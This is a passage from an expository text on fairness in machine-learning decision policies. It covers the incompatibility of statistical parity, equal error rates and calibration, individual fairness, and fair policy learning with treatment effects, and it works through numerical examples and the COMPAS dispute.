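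Some researchers use a weaker requirement, that only v₁, usually called the positive predictive value, be equal across groups. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), points out that all these definitions assume the decision cannot influence the outcome. Whether a person "would succeed" therefore must not depend on whether they get a place.

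The table gives these quantities for six policies in the running example. Each cell shows A first and B second.

| Policy | Treatment rate | TPR | FPR | v₁ | v₀ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 60% / 30% | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 74.5% |
| Parity, 60 in each group | 60% / 60% | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 68.5% |
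| Parity, 50 in each group | 50% / 50% | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 67.5% |
| Parity, 30 in each group | 30% / 30% | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 65.5% |
| Equal error rates | 44% / 39% | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 68.1% |
| Lottery, 45% chance | 45% / 45% | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 49.8% |

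The strong-only policy has equal predictive value across the groups because every treated person is strong and every untreated person is weak. Its error rates differ widely between the groups, although the overall share of wrong decisions is similar (24% in A and 27% in B). In A, it wrongly treats 12 people and wrongly refuses 12. In B, it wrongly treats 6 and wrongly refuses 21, so a member of B who would succeed has only a 53% chance of a place.

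### Parity and equal error rates

A group's treatment rate r combines the treated people who would succeed with the treated people who would fail. If b is the group's base rate,

r = TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b).

Suppose that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

r_A − r_B = (TPR − FPR) · (b_A − b_B).

The parity gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, as with the lottery in the table, people who would succeed and people who would fail are equally likely to get a place, so the decision carries no information about the outcome.

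*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows the same result geometrically. At a fixed treatment rate r, a group's possible combinations of FPR and TPR lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates cross only where TPR and FPR both equal r.

The equation also determines the size of the parity gap. The policy with equal error rates in the table treats, on average, 44.4 strong members of A, and all 30 strong members and 8.9 weak members of B. Its TPR exceeds its FPR by 0.37, and the base rates differ by 0.15, so the parity gap is 0.37 × 0.15, or about 5.6 points. More informative decisions would widen the gap, up to the 15-point difference in base rates. A policy with a modest parity gap may therefore have exactly equal error rates, and an auditor cannot learn anything about errors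 from the absence of a gap.

Error rates can differ substantially between groups under parity. *Classification* applies the criteria to a US credit score, using Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people. The lender in the exercise loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, and it maximizes profit while accepting every racial group at the same rate. Under this rule, the Black group's false positive rate is more than three times the Asian group's.

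### Parity and equal predictive value

A group's successes are all among either its treated or its untreated members, so

b = r · v₁ + (1 − r) · v₀.

If r, v₁ and v₀ are the same in both groups, the base rate b must be the same too. So when base rates differ, no policy can satisfy both criteria, not even a lottery. The lottery in the table treats 45% of each group, but 60% of those treated in A succeed, compared with 45% in B.

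With equal predictive value, the size of the parity gap is

r_A − r_B = (b_A − b_B) / (v₁ − v₀).

For the strong-only policy, the formula gives 0.15 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.30, which matches its actual gap of 30 points. Because v₁ − v₀ can be at most 1, the gap is never smaller than the difference in base rates. It grows as prediction gets worse, so poor information about applicants makes a policy with equal predictive value look less fair by treatment rates. The formula for equal error rates behaves in the opposite way.

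Parity can hold together with equal v₁, the success rate among the treated, if the success rate among the refused is allowed to differ. A programme that gives 30 places to each group, all to strong applicants, has equal treatment rates and an 80% success rate among the treated in both groups. Among the people it refuses, 51% would have succeeded in A and 30% in B. A proof that parity and predictive value conflict must therefore require equal success rates among both the treated and the refused.

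*Classification* explains why this conflict is so common. The best prediction of the outcome is automatically calibrated in every group, meaning that among people with a score of 0.8, 80% succeed whichever group they belong to. Ordinary machine learning aims at that prediction, so it often gets close to calibration without any fairness constraint. When base rates differ between groups, the average calibrated score differs too.

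### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Most public debate about impossible combinations concerns equal error rates and equal predictive value rather than parity. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend about equally often in both groups. Both were right about the data, because ProPublica had checked error rates and Northpointe had checked predictive value.

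Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the disagreement with an identity. Among treated people, successes make up a share b · TPR of the whole group and failures a share (1 − b) · FPR. The ratio of failures to successes must also equal (1 − v₁)/v₁, so

FPR = b/(1 − b) · (1 − v₁)/v₁ · TPR.

For COMPAS, "treated" means labelled high risk and "success" means reoffending. Of the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the Broward County data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so the odds b/(1 − b) are about 1.04 and 0.64. If a label had the same v₁ and the same TPR in both groups, its false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Some of ProPublica's critics thought its cut-off for "high risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates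 at a higher cut-off, as one would expect from the identity.

The identity leaves one loophole. A decision with no false positives has v₁ = 1 in both groups, and it can have the same TPR in both even if it misses many people who would succeed. Requiring equal v₀ closes the loophole. If both criteria hold in full, the two formulas for the parity gap must agree, which means that

(TPR − FPR) · (v₁ − v₀) = 1.

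Both factors lie between −1 and 1, so either both are 1 and every decision is right, or both are −1 and every decision is wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores. They require calibration within each group, and they require people who would succeed to have the same average score y in both groups. People who would fail must likewise have the same average score x. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

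(1 − b) · x + b · y = b.

Two groups with different base rates give two equations for x and y, whose only common solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who would fail then has a score of 0, and everyone who would succeed has a score of 1. The predictions of 0.8 and 0.3 in the running example are calibrated but far from perfect. People who would succeed score 0.70 on average in A and 0.57 in B, while people who would fail score 0.45 on average in A and 0.35 in B.

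Parity does not appear in either paper's theorem. Chouldechova defines it and then sets it aside as "a difficult criterion to motivate in the recidivism prediction setting". Kleinberg and colleagues remark after their proof that equal average scores conflict with calibration, and also with their two conditions on x and y taken together. Equal treatment rates do conflict with other criteria, but it is a mistake to cite either theorem as proof. *Classification* proves all three conflicts, and so do Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Conflicts of this kind were known before 2016. As Matsui Smola and Smola recall, by the 1970s researchers studying educational and employment tests had found that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

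### Keeping parity and half of equal error rates

A decision maker who wants parity can still equalize one of the two error rates. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing. The school might want to select privileged and underprivileged students at the same rate, and also to miss students in need equally often in both groups. The second aim requires an equal TPR, if "positive" means that a student would fail without help.

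In the running example, the best policy with parity has a TPR of 0.80 in A and 0.73 in B. To equalize them while keeping 60 places in each group, the programme could treat 52 strong and 8 weak members of A instead of 60 strong ones. It would then reach 44 of the 60 members of A who would succeed, which matches B's 33 of 45. But this change helps nobody in B, raises the FPR in A from 0.30 to 0.40, and lowers overall accuracy from 68.5% to 64.5%.

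Choosing a different common rate avoids this. With 50 places in each group and strong applicants treated first, the programme treats 50 strong members of A, and 30 strong and 20 weak members of B. The TPR is two thirds in both groups, and accuracy is 67.5%, the highest any policy with parity and an equal TPR can reach here. The FPR still differs, at 0.25 in A and 0.36 in B. It must differ, because if both error rates were equal, the decision would have to be uninformative.

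The mortgage example in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* has the same structure but a larger difference in base rates. A third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers would repay on time. If a bank preselects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who would repay on time, it also preselects 10% of the experienced workers who would not and about 26% of the young workers who would not.

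Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, worked out which of six common fairness measures, including demographic parity, can be satisfied together. They found 12 combinations to which no other measure can be added. Seven of these contain two measures and five contain three, so in general no four of the measures can be satisfied at once.

### What the proofs assume

The criteria conflict only if they apply to the same thing. A score can be calibrated in both groups while the decisions based on it have equal treatment rates. All the parity policies in the running example use calibrated predictions of 0.8 and 0.3 and equalize treatment rates by applying different cut-offs to the two groups. Decisions based on a calibrated score can also have equal error rates, under conditions that Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) worked out, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*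 (2026) recounts. So a law requiring calibrated scores is compatible with one requiring equal treatment rates, provided that the decision maker may set a separate cut-off for each group.

Equal base rates remove all three conflicts, but they don't guarantee that a policy meets any of the criteria. Groups B and C above, for instance, have the same base rate but different treatment rates under a cut-off of 0.5.

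*Classification* notes that the proof for parity and equal error rates also requires an outcome with only two values. Suppose a course has three possible results: fail, pass and distinction. A policy treats future failures with probability 0, future passes with probability 0.5 and future distinctions with probability 1. One group has 20% failures, 60% passes and 20% distinctions, while the other has 40%, 20% and 40%. The treatment rate is 50% in both groups, people with the same future result have the same chance of treatment, and treatment depends strongly on that result. The rates match because the second group's additional failures and additional distinctions offset each other. The exception depends on such a coincidence, so it is of little use where one group simply has better results than the other.

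People may also change their behavior in response to a policy. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models this and constructs rules that have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive value, even when the groups differ substantially in their costs and in how informative their signals are. Chouldechova's identity still holds, because it is arithmetic, but the base rates are no longer fixed in advance. How much this helps a real lender or court depends on whether people know the rule and can act on it.

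### Approximate versions

Decision makers rarely need exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem doesn't show how close to equal or perfect these must be for a tolerance of, say, five points.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a usable bound for parity and equal error rates. Let ε be the parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Then in each group

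|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |b_A − b_B|.

The left side measures how informative the decision is. If base rates differ by 15 points and the decision maker tolerates five points on each criterion, TPR and FPR can differ by at most 0.67, which is a loose limit. In the running example, the programme could treat 45 strong members of A and, in B, 30 strong and 10 weak members. The parity gap would then be exactly five points, the TPR 0.60 in both groups, and the FPRs 0.225 in A and 0.236 in B. Accuracy would be 68%, half a point below that of the best policy with exact parity. If the base rates differed by only 10 points, the bound would rule out nothing.

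Parity and equal predictive value are much harder to reconcile. Splitting the difference in base rates into a part due to unequal treatment rates and a part due to unequal predictive values gives

ε + κ ≥ |b_A − b_B|,

where κ is the larger of the gaps in v₁ and v₀. Better prediction does not relax this limit. With base rates 15 points apart, a tolerance of five points on each criterion is impossible to meet, whatever the decision maker knows about the applicants.

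Bell and colleagues studied whether the three criteria in the COMPAS dispute, equal FPR, equal false negative rate (1 − TPR) and equal positive predictive value, can hold together approximately. On a grid of possible rates, the number of feasible combinations rose from 3,640 with no tolerance for differences between groups to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

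Five real datasets gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, and only three had no feasible solution whatever share of people was selected. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%. A German test taken by rural and urban students in Ukraine had base rates of 27% and 9% and no solution. A task about commuting times in the US had a slightly larger difference between racial groups, with base rates from 49% to 69%, but had solutions for anything from 5% to 55% of people selected. Chouldechova's identity may explain this, because it depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, which is about 3.9 in the Ukrainian case and 2.4 in the US one.

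These results are encouraging, but they show only that a suitable selection exists, because an optimization program picked the people using their recorded outcomes. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find such a selection from the features alone. They also did not include parity among the criteria they combined. They mention a method by Hsu and colleagues (2022) that optimizes parity, equal error rates and predictive value together, but the limit on ε + κ applies to that method too.

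*The Pokémon Theorem* shows that if two groups' features have different distributions, a policy that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria still violates some other criterion. "Criterion" here broadly means any comparison of the two groups' averages of some function of their features. Many differences in these averages have nothing to do with the decision, and few people would call them unfair. The theorem is a good argument against treating a finite list of satisfied criteria as proof that a policy is fair, but it does not show that every policy is unfair in a way someone would recognize.

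### Treating similar people similarly

The criteria so far compare groups. Dwork and colleagues expressed their alternative, similar treatment for similar individuals, as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a small change in a person can change the decision. Let d(x, y) be an agreed distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. For a yes-or-no action, the condition is

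|P(treated | x) − P(treated | y)| ≤ d(x, y).

They proved that the largest parity gap this condition allows equals the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the Wasserstein distance used in the earlier analysis of errors. If the two groups have similar distributions of people, treating similar people similarly is enough to bring the treatment rates close together.

In the running example, group B would have the same mix of applicants as group A if 30% of its members moved from weak to strong. If d is the distance between a strong and a weak applicant, the gap in treatment rates can be at most 0.3 × d. Setting d to 1 allows the strong-only policy, which has a gap of 30 points. Setting d to 0.5, the difference between strong and weak applicants' chances of success, limits the gap to 15 points.

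Requiring exact parity as well as similar treatment for similar people can leave only trivial policies. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender with a better and a worse loan offer. Nearly all members of a small minority have low credit scores, as do some members of the majority. To achieve parity, the lender must show the minority the better offer as often as it does the majority. Majority members with low scores must then get the same treatment as the minority, because they are similar to them. If every member of the minority has a low score, the lender ends up showing everyone the same mix of offers regardless of credit. Combining parity with parity conditional on strength had the same effect in the running example.

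Their solution keeps parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment between groups. The method matches members of the minority to members of the majority so that the total distance is as small as possible, then gives each minority member the treatment of their match. With d = 1 in the running example, strong members of B match strong members of A. A weak member of B matches a strong member of A with probability 3/7 and a weak one with probability 4/7. If the policy treats only the strong in A, every strong member of B gets a place and every weak member has a 3/7 chance of one, so 30 of the 70 weak members get places. This is the most accurate policy that satisfies parity, with the tie among weak members of B broken by lot. It treats equals equally within B, but a weak applicant has a 43% chance of a place in B and none in A.

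The conflict also affects decisions about amounts. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that the prediction with the lowest squared error under parity violates the Lipschitz condition, no matter which fixed multiple of the distance limits the difference in treatment. One assumption of the proof is that the original prediction does not already satisfy parity. The violation appears in the earlier salary example, where a minority candidate with a prediction of 40,000 receives 48,000. If the groups' predictions differ by 10,000 at every rank, a majority candidate with the same prediction receives only 38,000.

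Whether the two candidates with predictions of 40,000 are similar depends on the distance measure. Dwork and colleagues suggest that one could adjust it, on the view that measured qualifications understate the potential of people with less access to resources. The strongest members of the minority would then count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. If the measure compares people only by their rank within their own group, the distance between the groups is zero, and treating similar people similarly guarantees parity. On that measure, the two candidates are not similar, because their ranks differ.

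## Equal treatment rates when treatment changes the outcome

The criteria based on error rates and predictive value assume that a decision does not affect the outcome. That assumption fails for training courses, medical treatments and reminders, whose purpose is to change outcomes. In these cases, equalizing treatment rates across groups can make the benefits of treatment less equal, and vice versa.

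### Ranking people by treatment effect

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0), a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, potential outcomes. Since nobody can observe both for the same person, data can at best reveal the average treatment effect among people with the same features x and sensitive attribute s:

τ(x, s) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x, s].

The value of a policy π then splits into two terms:

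V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X, S) · τ(X, S)].

E[Y(0)] is the average outcome if nobody gets the treatment, and no policy changes it. A policy can raise its value only through the treatment's effects on the people it treats, so a programme with limited places should give them to the people with the largest treatment effects. The threshold rule derived earlier still holds, with the net benefit b equal to the treatment effect minus the cost of treatment.

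Ranking people by predicted success can give the opposite order. Suppose success in the running example means finding a job, and the chances of 0.8 and 0.3 apply only to applicants who get a place.

| | Chance of a job with a place | Chance without a place | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If a programme gives all 90 of its places to strong applicants, it adds 90 × 0.1 = 9 jobs. Giving them to weak applicants instead adds 18. The parity gap also changes direction, because the first policy treats 60% of A and 30% of B, while drawing the 90 places by lot from the 110 weak applicants treats about 33% of A and 57% of B. So the parity gap under a policy based on predictions is little help in predicting the gap under a policy based on effects.

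In this case, parity results in only half a job fewer than the maximum of 18. With 45 places in each group, the programme can treat 40 weak and 5 strong members of A and 45 weak members of B, which adds 17.5 jobs.

Many programmes instead give priority to people with the worst predicted outcome without help. This would work in the example, but only because weak applicants happen to benefit more from a place. If their chance of a job without a place were 0.25, a place would raise it by 0.05. Places would then do more good among strong applicants, even though weak applicants would still be less likely to get a job without one.

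*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) found a similar problem in a field experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York. The college sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Sending them only to the half of students with the largest estimated effects would have achieved about 68% of that gain, compared with 50% for a random half. Targeting the students least likely to apply did very poorly. The best approach prioritized students with a middling chance of applying, who perhaps needed only a reminder, and achieved around 75% of the gain.

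Estimating effects is harder than predicting outcomes, so errors could make targeting by estimated effect worse than targeting by risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tested this on five datasets. In all five, targeting by estimated effect improved the average outcome at least as much as targeting by risk, even when the estimates were fairly badly biased. The advantage shrank when the welfare measure gave more weight to people at high risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be strong moral reasons to help those in greatest need first, even if others would gain more. A decision maker who accepts such reasons is maximizing something other than the average outcome and should say so, because the choice affects which group gets more places.

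### What past records must satisfy

In the reminder experiment, reminders were assigned at random, so Athey and colleagues could estimate their effects by comparing similar students with and without one. Policy learning more often relies on records of decisions that officials or lenders made for their own reasons. Researchers can estimate treatment effects from such records only under two conditions.

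One condition is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same recorded features, those who got the treatment must not differ systematically in their potential outcomes from those who did not. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the records, but 50 are motivated and find jobs with probability 0.3, while the other 50 find jobs with probability 0.1. A training course changes neither probability. A caseworker who can see motivation sends 40 motivated applicants and 10 others on the course. On average, 26% of the people on the course find jobs, compared with 14% of the rest. Comparing these rates gives an estimated effect of 12 points, but the true effect is zero. If caseworkers chose people this way only in group A, a policy learned from the records would favour A for no good reason. Nobody can rule out such confounding from the records alone.

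The records must also have overlap, meaning that every kind of person sometimes got the treatment and sometimes did not. Frauen and colleagues require this for every combination of features and sensitive attribute. A past policy with a strict cut-off violates it. If a programme has only admitted strong applicants, its records contain no evidence about what would happen if weak members of B got places to equalize the rates. A parity requirement is most likely to change treatment for people like these, about whom past decisions provide the least evidence.

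If both conditions hold, an analyst can estimate the value of a policy that nobody has tried. Let e be the probability that a person with given features and sensitive attribute got the treatment in the past, and let A be 1 for people who got it and 0 for the rest. Then

V(π) = E[ π · (A/e) · Y + (1 − π) · ((1 − A)/(1 − e)) · Y ].

The weights correct for the past policy rarely treating some kinds of people. If one in four people of some kind got a place, each person who got one counts four times when the new policy would treat everyone of that kind. The estimate becomes unreliable when e is close to 0 or 1, because a few people then have very large weights.

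### Two forms of value fairness

Let V_s(π) be the average outcome in group s under policy π. For value fairness, Frauen and colleagues adapt two requirements from research on dividing resources:

- Envy-free fairness with tolerance α requires |V_s(π) − V_s′(π)| ≤ α for every pair of groups.
- Max-min fairness requires the policy to make the lowest V_s(π) as high as possible.

Both compare outcomes rather than the gains from treatment. In the running example, 46% of A and 28% of B would find jobs without the programme. Giving each group 45 places, with weak applicants first, adds 8.5 jobs in A and 9 in B, so the groups benefit almost equally. But 54.5% of A and 37% of B then have jobs, and envy-free fairness measures this 17.5-point difference. Even treating everyone in B and nobody in A would leave B at 45% and A at 46%. No allocation of places could equalize the outcomes, and getting close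 would mean refusing places to people in A who would benefit from them.

Max-min fairness does not reward such refusals, since making the better-off group worse off doesn't help the worse-off one. But Frauen and colleagues prove that if the policy may use the sensitive attribute freely, the best unrestricted policy already satisfies max-min fairness. Each group's average outcome depends only on decisions about its own members, so a policy that can treat the groups separately can use the best rule for each and give every group its highest possible average. This maximizes both the overall average and the lowest group average.

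The argument fails if something links the decisions about the two groups, such as a fixed number of places. With 90 places, max-min fairness would give all of them to B (70 weak and 20 strong applicants) and would add 16 jobs instead of 18. Action fairness also links the groups, because the policy cannot change the treatment rate in one without changing it in the other.

### Equal rates with unequal benefits

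Frauen and colleagues combine action fairness with value fairness in a simulated lending problem with 3,000 applicants. Under their strict definition of action fairness, the policy may not use the sensitive attribute. Their results table shows all figures multiplied by ten, so the unrestricted policy's gap in treatment rates, listed as 2.42, is 24.2 percentage points. The policy values below are also multiplied by ten.

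| Policy | Overall value | Value in group 0 | Value in group 1 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 24.2 points |
| Best policy with action fairness | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Action fairness with a penalty on the difference in value | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 7.5 points |
| Action fairness with max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

The top two rows are for policies that use the true effects, and the other two are for policies learned from data. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 has the same figures as the earlier preprint. It also reports a repeat of the experiment with ten runs instead of five, in which none of these policy values changes by more than 0.04.

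Action fairness lowers the overall value by 0.21, and the whole loss falls on group 0, which already had the lower value. This happens because of how the simulation is designed. For the quarter of applicants with the highest values of one feature unrelated to group, a loan has an effect of +0.3 in group 1 and −0.3 in group 0. The unrestricted policy lends to these applicants only in group 1, which accounts for a parity gap of about 25 points. A policy with action fairness must treat them alike in both groups. The averages imply that group 1 makes up about 70% of applicants, so lending to this quarter in both groups gives a higher total than lending to it in neither. This should reduce the value in group 0 by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 0.75 on the table's scale, which is close to the reported fall of 0.73.

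Under max-min fairness, the policy apparently stops lending to this quarter of applicants in both groups, so group 0 recovers its loss and group 1 loses about as much. Rates and values are now equal across the groups, but compared with the unrestricted policy, group 1's value is halved and group 0's is unchanged. The simulation shows that equal rates can remove almost all of a group's benefit when the same treatment helps one group and harms the other, and that equalizing the benefits afterwards may only reduce the other group's benefit. It does not show that equal rates usually have these effects.

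"Value" here need not mean benefit to the applicants. Frauen and colleagues suggest that the outcome could be the lender's profit. Max-min fairness would then make each group equally profitable, which is not what a borrower means by fair. Bian and colleagues avoid this problem by using two outcomes, one that the decision maker wants to maximize and one that matters for fairness. In their insurance example, these are the company's revenue and the customers' welfare.

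Language courses are a more familiar example of a treatment that can help one group and harm another. Bearth and colleagues consider an employment office that offers courses in the local language. Foreign jobseekers may need one, but a native speaker learns nothing from it and may stay unemployed for longer, so it makes no sense to send equal shares of natives and foreigners on the course.

Suppose the course raises a foreigner's chance of a job by 20 points and lowers a native's by 10, and the office knows nothing else about them. If half of the jobseekers are foreign, the best policy with equal rates sends everyone on the course. If only a fifth are foreign, it sends nobody. In both cases one group gets the wrong treatment, and which group depends on the groups' sizes and the course's effect on each. Conditional parity avoids the problem if the office accepts language skills as a legitimate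 ground, because it then requires equal rates only among people who speak the language equally well.

Bearth and colleagues conclude that action fairness is most relevant when the effect has the same sign in every group, even if its size differs. Equal rates then give each group a share of a treatment that helps its members. It is sensible to check the sign of the effect in each group before imposing equal rates, but this requires estimates of the effects by group, which an audit of treatment rates doesn't provide.

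### When a policy can be fair in both actions and outcomes

Bian and colleagues ask when one policy can satisfy both kinds of fairness exactly. Under their definitions, this requires that two people with the same covariates x have the same probability of treatment and the same expected outcome, whatever their groups.

Let D₁(x) be the difference in expected outcome between group 1 and group 0 if both get the treatment, and D₀(x) the difference if neither does. If both groups have the same probability p of treatment, their expected outcomes differ by

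p · D₁(x) + (1 − p) · D₀(x).

This difference has to be zero, which gives

p = D₀(x) / (D₀(x) − D₁(x)).

The result is a valid probability only if D₁(x) and D₀(x) have opposite signs or one of them is zero. The theorem states that a policy that is fair in both senses exists if and only if D₁(x) · D₀(x) ≤ 0 for every x. This means that neither group may be ahead both with and without the treatment at any x.

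The derivation also shows why Bian and colleagues find that such a policy is essentially unique if it exists. Fairness alone fixes p for each x, so the decision maker cannot adjust p to raise the policy value or stay within a budget. The exception is when D₁(x) and D₀(x) are both zero, in which case any p works.

Suppose that women with a certain test score have a 60% chance of getting a job if they take a course and 30% if they don't, while men with the same score have a 50% chance with the course and 40% without it. D₁ is then 0.1 and D₀ is −0.1, so p must be 0.5, which gives both sexes a 45% chance. The only policy that is fair in both senses therefore leaves both sexes worse off than treating everyone, which would give women a 60% chance and men 50%.

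Outcome fairness alone is easier to achieve, because the policy may treat the two groups at different rates. A policy can satisfy it whenever the groups' ranges of achievable outcomes overlap. Here the policy can set women's chance anywhere from 30% to 60% and men's anywhere from 40% to 50%. Giving the course to all the men and two thirds of the women brings both groups to 50%.

The theorem does not apply to equal treatment rates. In the running example, the chance of a job depends only on strength and on getting a place, so D₁ and D₀ are zero for both strong and weak applicants. Every policy that ignores the group is therefore fair in both of Bian and colleagues' senses, including the strong-only policy, which has a parity gap of 30 points. For whole groups, equal rates and equal outcomes cannot both hold in this example, because A's outcome is always higher than B's.

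Even under the covariate-conditional definitions, equal decisions often leave outcomes unequal. Bian and colleagues mention trainees who cannot finish a course because they lack transport or have to look after relatives, and drivers in the same insurance class whose claims face different delays. A policy that only assigns course places or insurance classes can do little about these causes. When no policy is fair in both decisions and outcomes, Bian and colleagues look for policies where reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other, and choose the one with the highest policy value.

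### Putting benefit before fairness

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, reverse that order. They start with policies that no group could improve on without loss to another, the Pareto frontier, and then choose the fairest one. The frontier consists of the policies that maximize

α · W₁(π) + (1 − α) · W₀(π)

for some weight α between 0 and 1, where W_s is the average gain in group s compared with treating nobody. Fairness determines the weight, so the decision maker does not have to defend a particular one. The measure of unfairness can be the parity gap, the difference between the groups' gains, or the incentive that people would have to misreport their group.

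Treating nobody is fair by the first two of these measures, since it gives every group a treatment rate of zero and a gain of zero. Viviano and Bradic rule it out because using the available places would help one group without harming the other. In the running example with 90 places, any split between A and B is on the frontier as long as weak applicants come first within each group. If the parity gap is the measure of unfairness, their method therefore gives each group 45 places, and the two approaches agree in this case.

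They disagree in the student loan example of Frauen and colleagues, where half of the men and half of the women have high grades. Without a loan, men with high grades have an outcome of 0 and everyone else has an outcome of 1. A loan improves the outcome of men with high grades by 1, worsens that of women with high grades by 2, and worsens everyone else's by 1.

| Policy | Share of high-grade men with loans | Share of high-grade women with loans | Average outcome, men | Average outcome, women |
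|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Action fairness | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Action fairness and max-min fairness | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

(The paper adds the outcomes for the two grades instead of averaging them, so its group values are twice as large.) If the policy may use gender, the unrestricted policy is the only one on the frontier, because it gives both sexes their best possible outcome. Viviano and Bradic would choose it despite its parity gap of 50 points. If the law bars the policy from using gender, they first exclude the policies that do and then look for the frontier among the rest. Every policy on that frontier gives loans to the same share of high-grade men and women, and so has equal treatment rates.

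The choice between the approaches depends on whether equal access matters apart from its results. Bearth and colleagues maximize policy value subject to parity, which allows a group to lose some benefit for the sake of fairness. That may be reasonable for public offices or university places, where being passed over is itself a harm, but it is much harder to defend for a medical treatment that one group doesn't need.

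*Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures gains from a different baseline, the policy already in place. Its equal-benefit constraint requires the improvement from a new policy to have the same distribution in every group. Suppose the programme currently gives its 90 places to strong applicants, which adds 6 jobs in A and 3 in B compared with no programme. Switching to 45 places in each group, with weak applicants first, would raise these figures to 8.5 and 9, a gain of 2.5 jobs in A and 6 in B. To equalize the average improvement, the programme would have to give about 57 places to A and 33 to B, which would add about 3.7 jobs in each group compared with the current policy.

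The constraint therefore preserves the advantage A had under the old policy. Gultchin and colleagues intend it for cases where the existing differences are legitimate, such as tax rules that favour working mothers, or where the decision maker only wants to avoid widening a gap. For illegitimate differences, they propose another constraint, which limits how much the action's effect varies between groups. This second constraint leaves in place any difference the available actions cannot change.

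Equal benefit is also difficult to verify. Nobody observes the same person under both the old and the new policy, so the data cannot fully determine how the improvements are distributed. Gultchin and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on that distribution, assuming that outcomes under the two policies follow a joint normal distribution, and match the bounds across groups.

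## Methods for learning a policy with equal treatment rates

The formulas for the best policy assume that the decision maker knows everyone's chance of success or treatment effect. A learning method has to estimate these from past records while keeping treatment rates equal across groups. To equalize the rates, it can change the data before learning, constrain the learning, or adjust the decisions afterwards.

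### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The simplest method, deleting the sensitive attribute and learning a policy from the other features, does not guarantee equal treatment rates. The strong-only policy never uses the group and still has a parity gap of 30 points. Any feature whose distribution differs between the groups can act as a proxy, and a policy that combines many features can in effect depend on the group even if each feature is only weakly related to it.

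Deleting the attribute can narrow the gap without closing it. In a policy that Bearth and colleagues learned from the Swiss unemployment records, Cramér's V between course and group fell from 0.459 to 0.266 when the policy could not use sex and nationality. When the outcome was employment measured later, after the courses had stopped keeping people out of work, deleting the attributes made the assignments less equal.

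Preventing a policy from using group membership can make treatment rates less equal. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that 80% of A and 20% of B have a degree. A course raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points for people in A with a degree and people in B without one. It lowers the chance by 10 points for people in B with a degree and by 50 points for people in A without one. A policy that can use group membership treats everyone who benefits, which is 80% of each group. A policy that can use only the degree treats everyone who has one, which is 80% of A and 20% of B, because the course raises the average chance of a job among people with a degree and lowers it among the rest.

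### Replacing features by ranks

If the features contain no information about the group, no policy based on them can treat the groups at different rates. Bearth and colleagues therefore replace each feature by the person's rank within their own group. The person in position k of n gets the rank (k − 1)/(n − 1), so ranks run from 0 to 1 in every group. For example, here are the past earnings of five people in each group:

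| Rank within the group | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings in A | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
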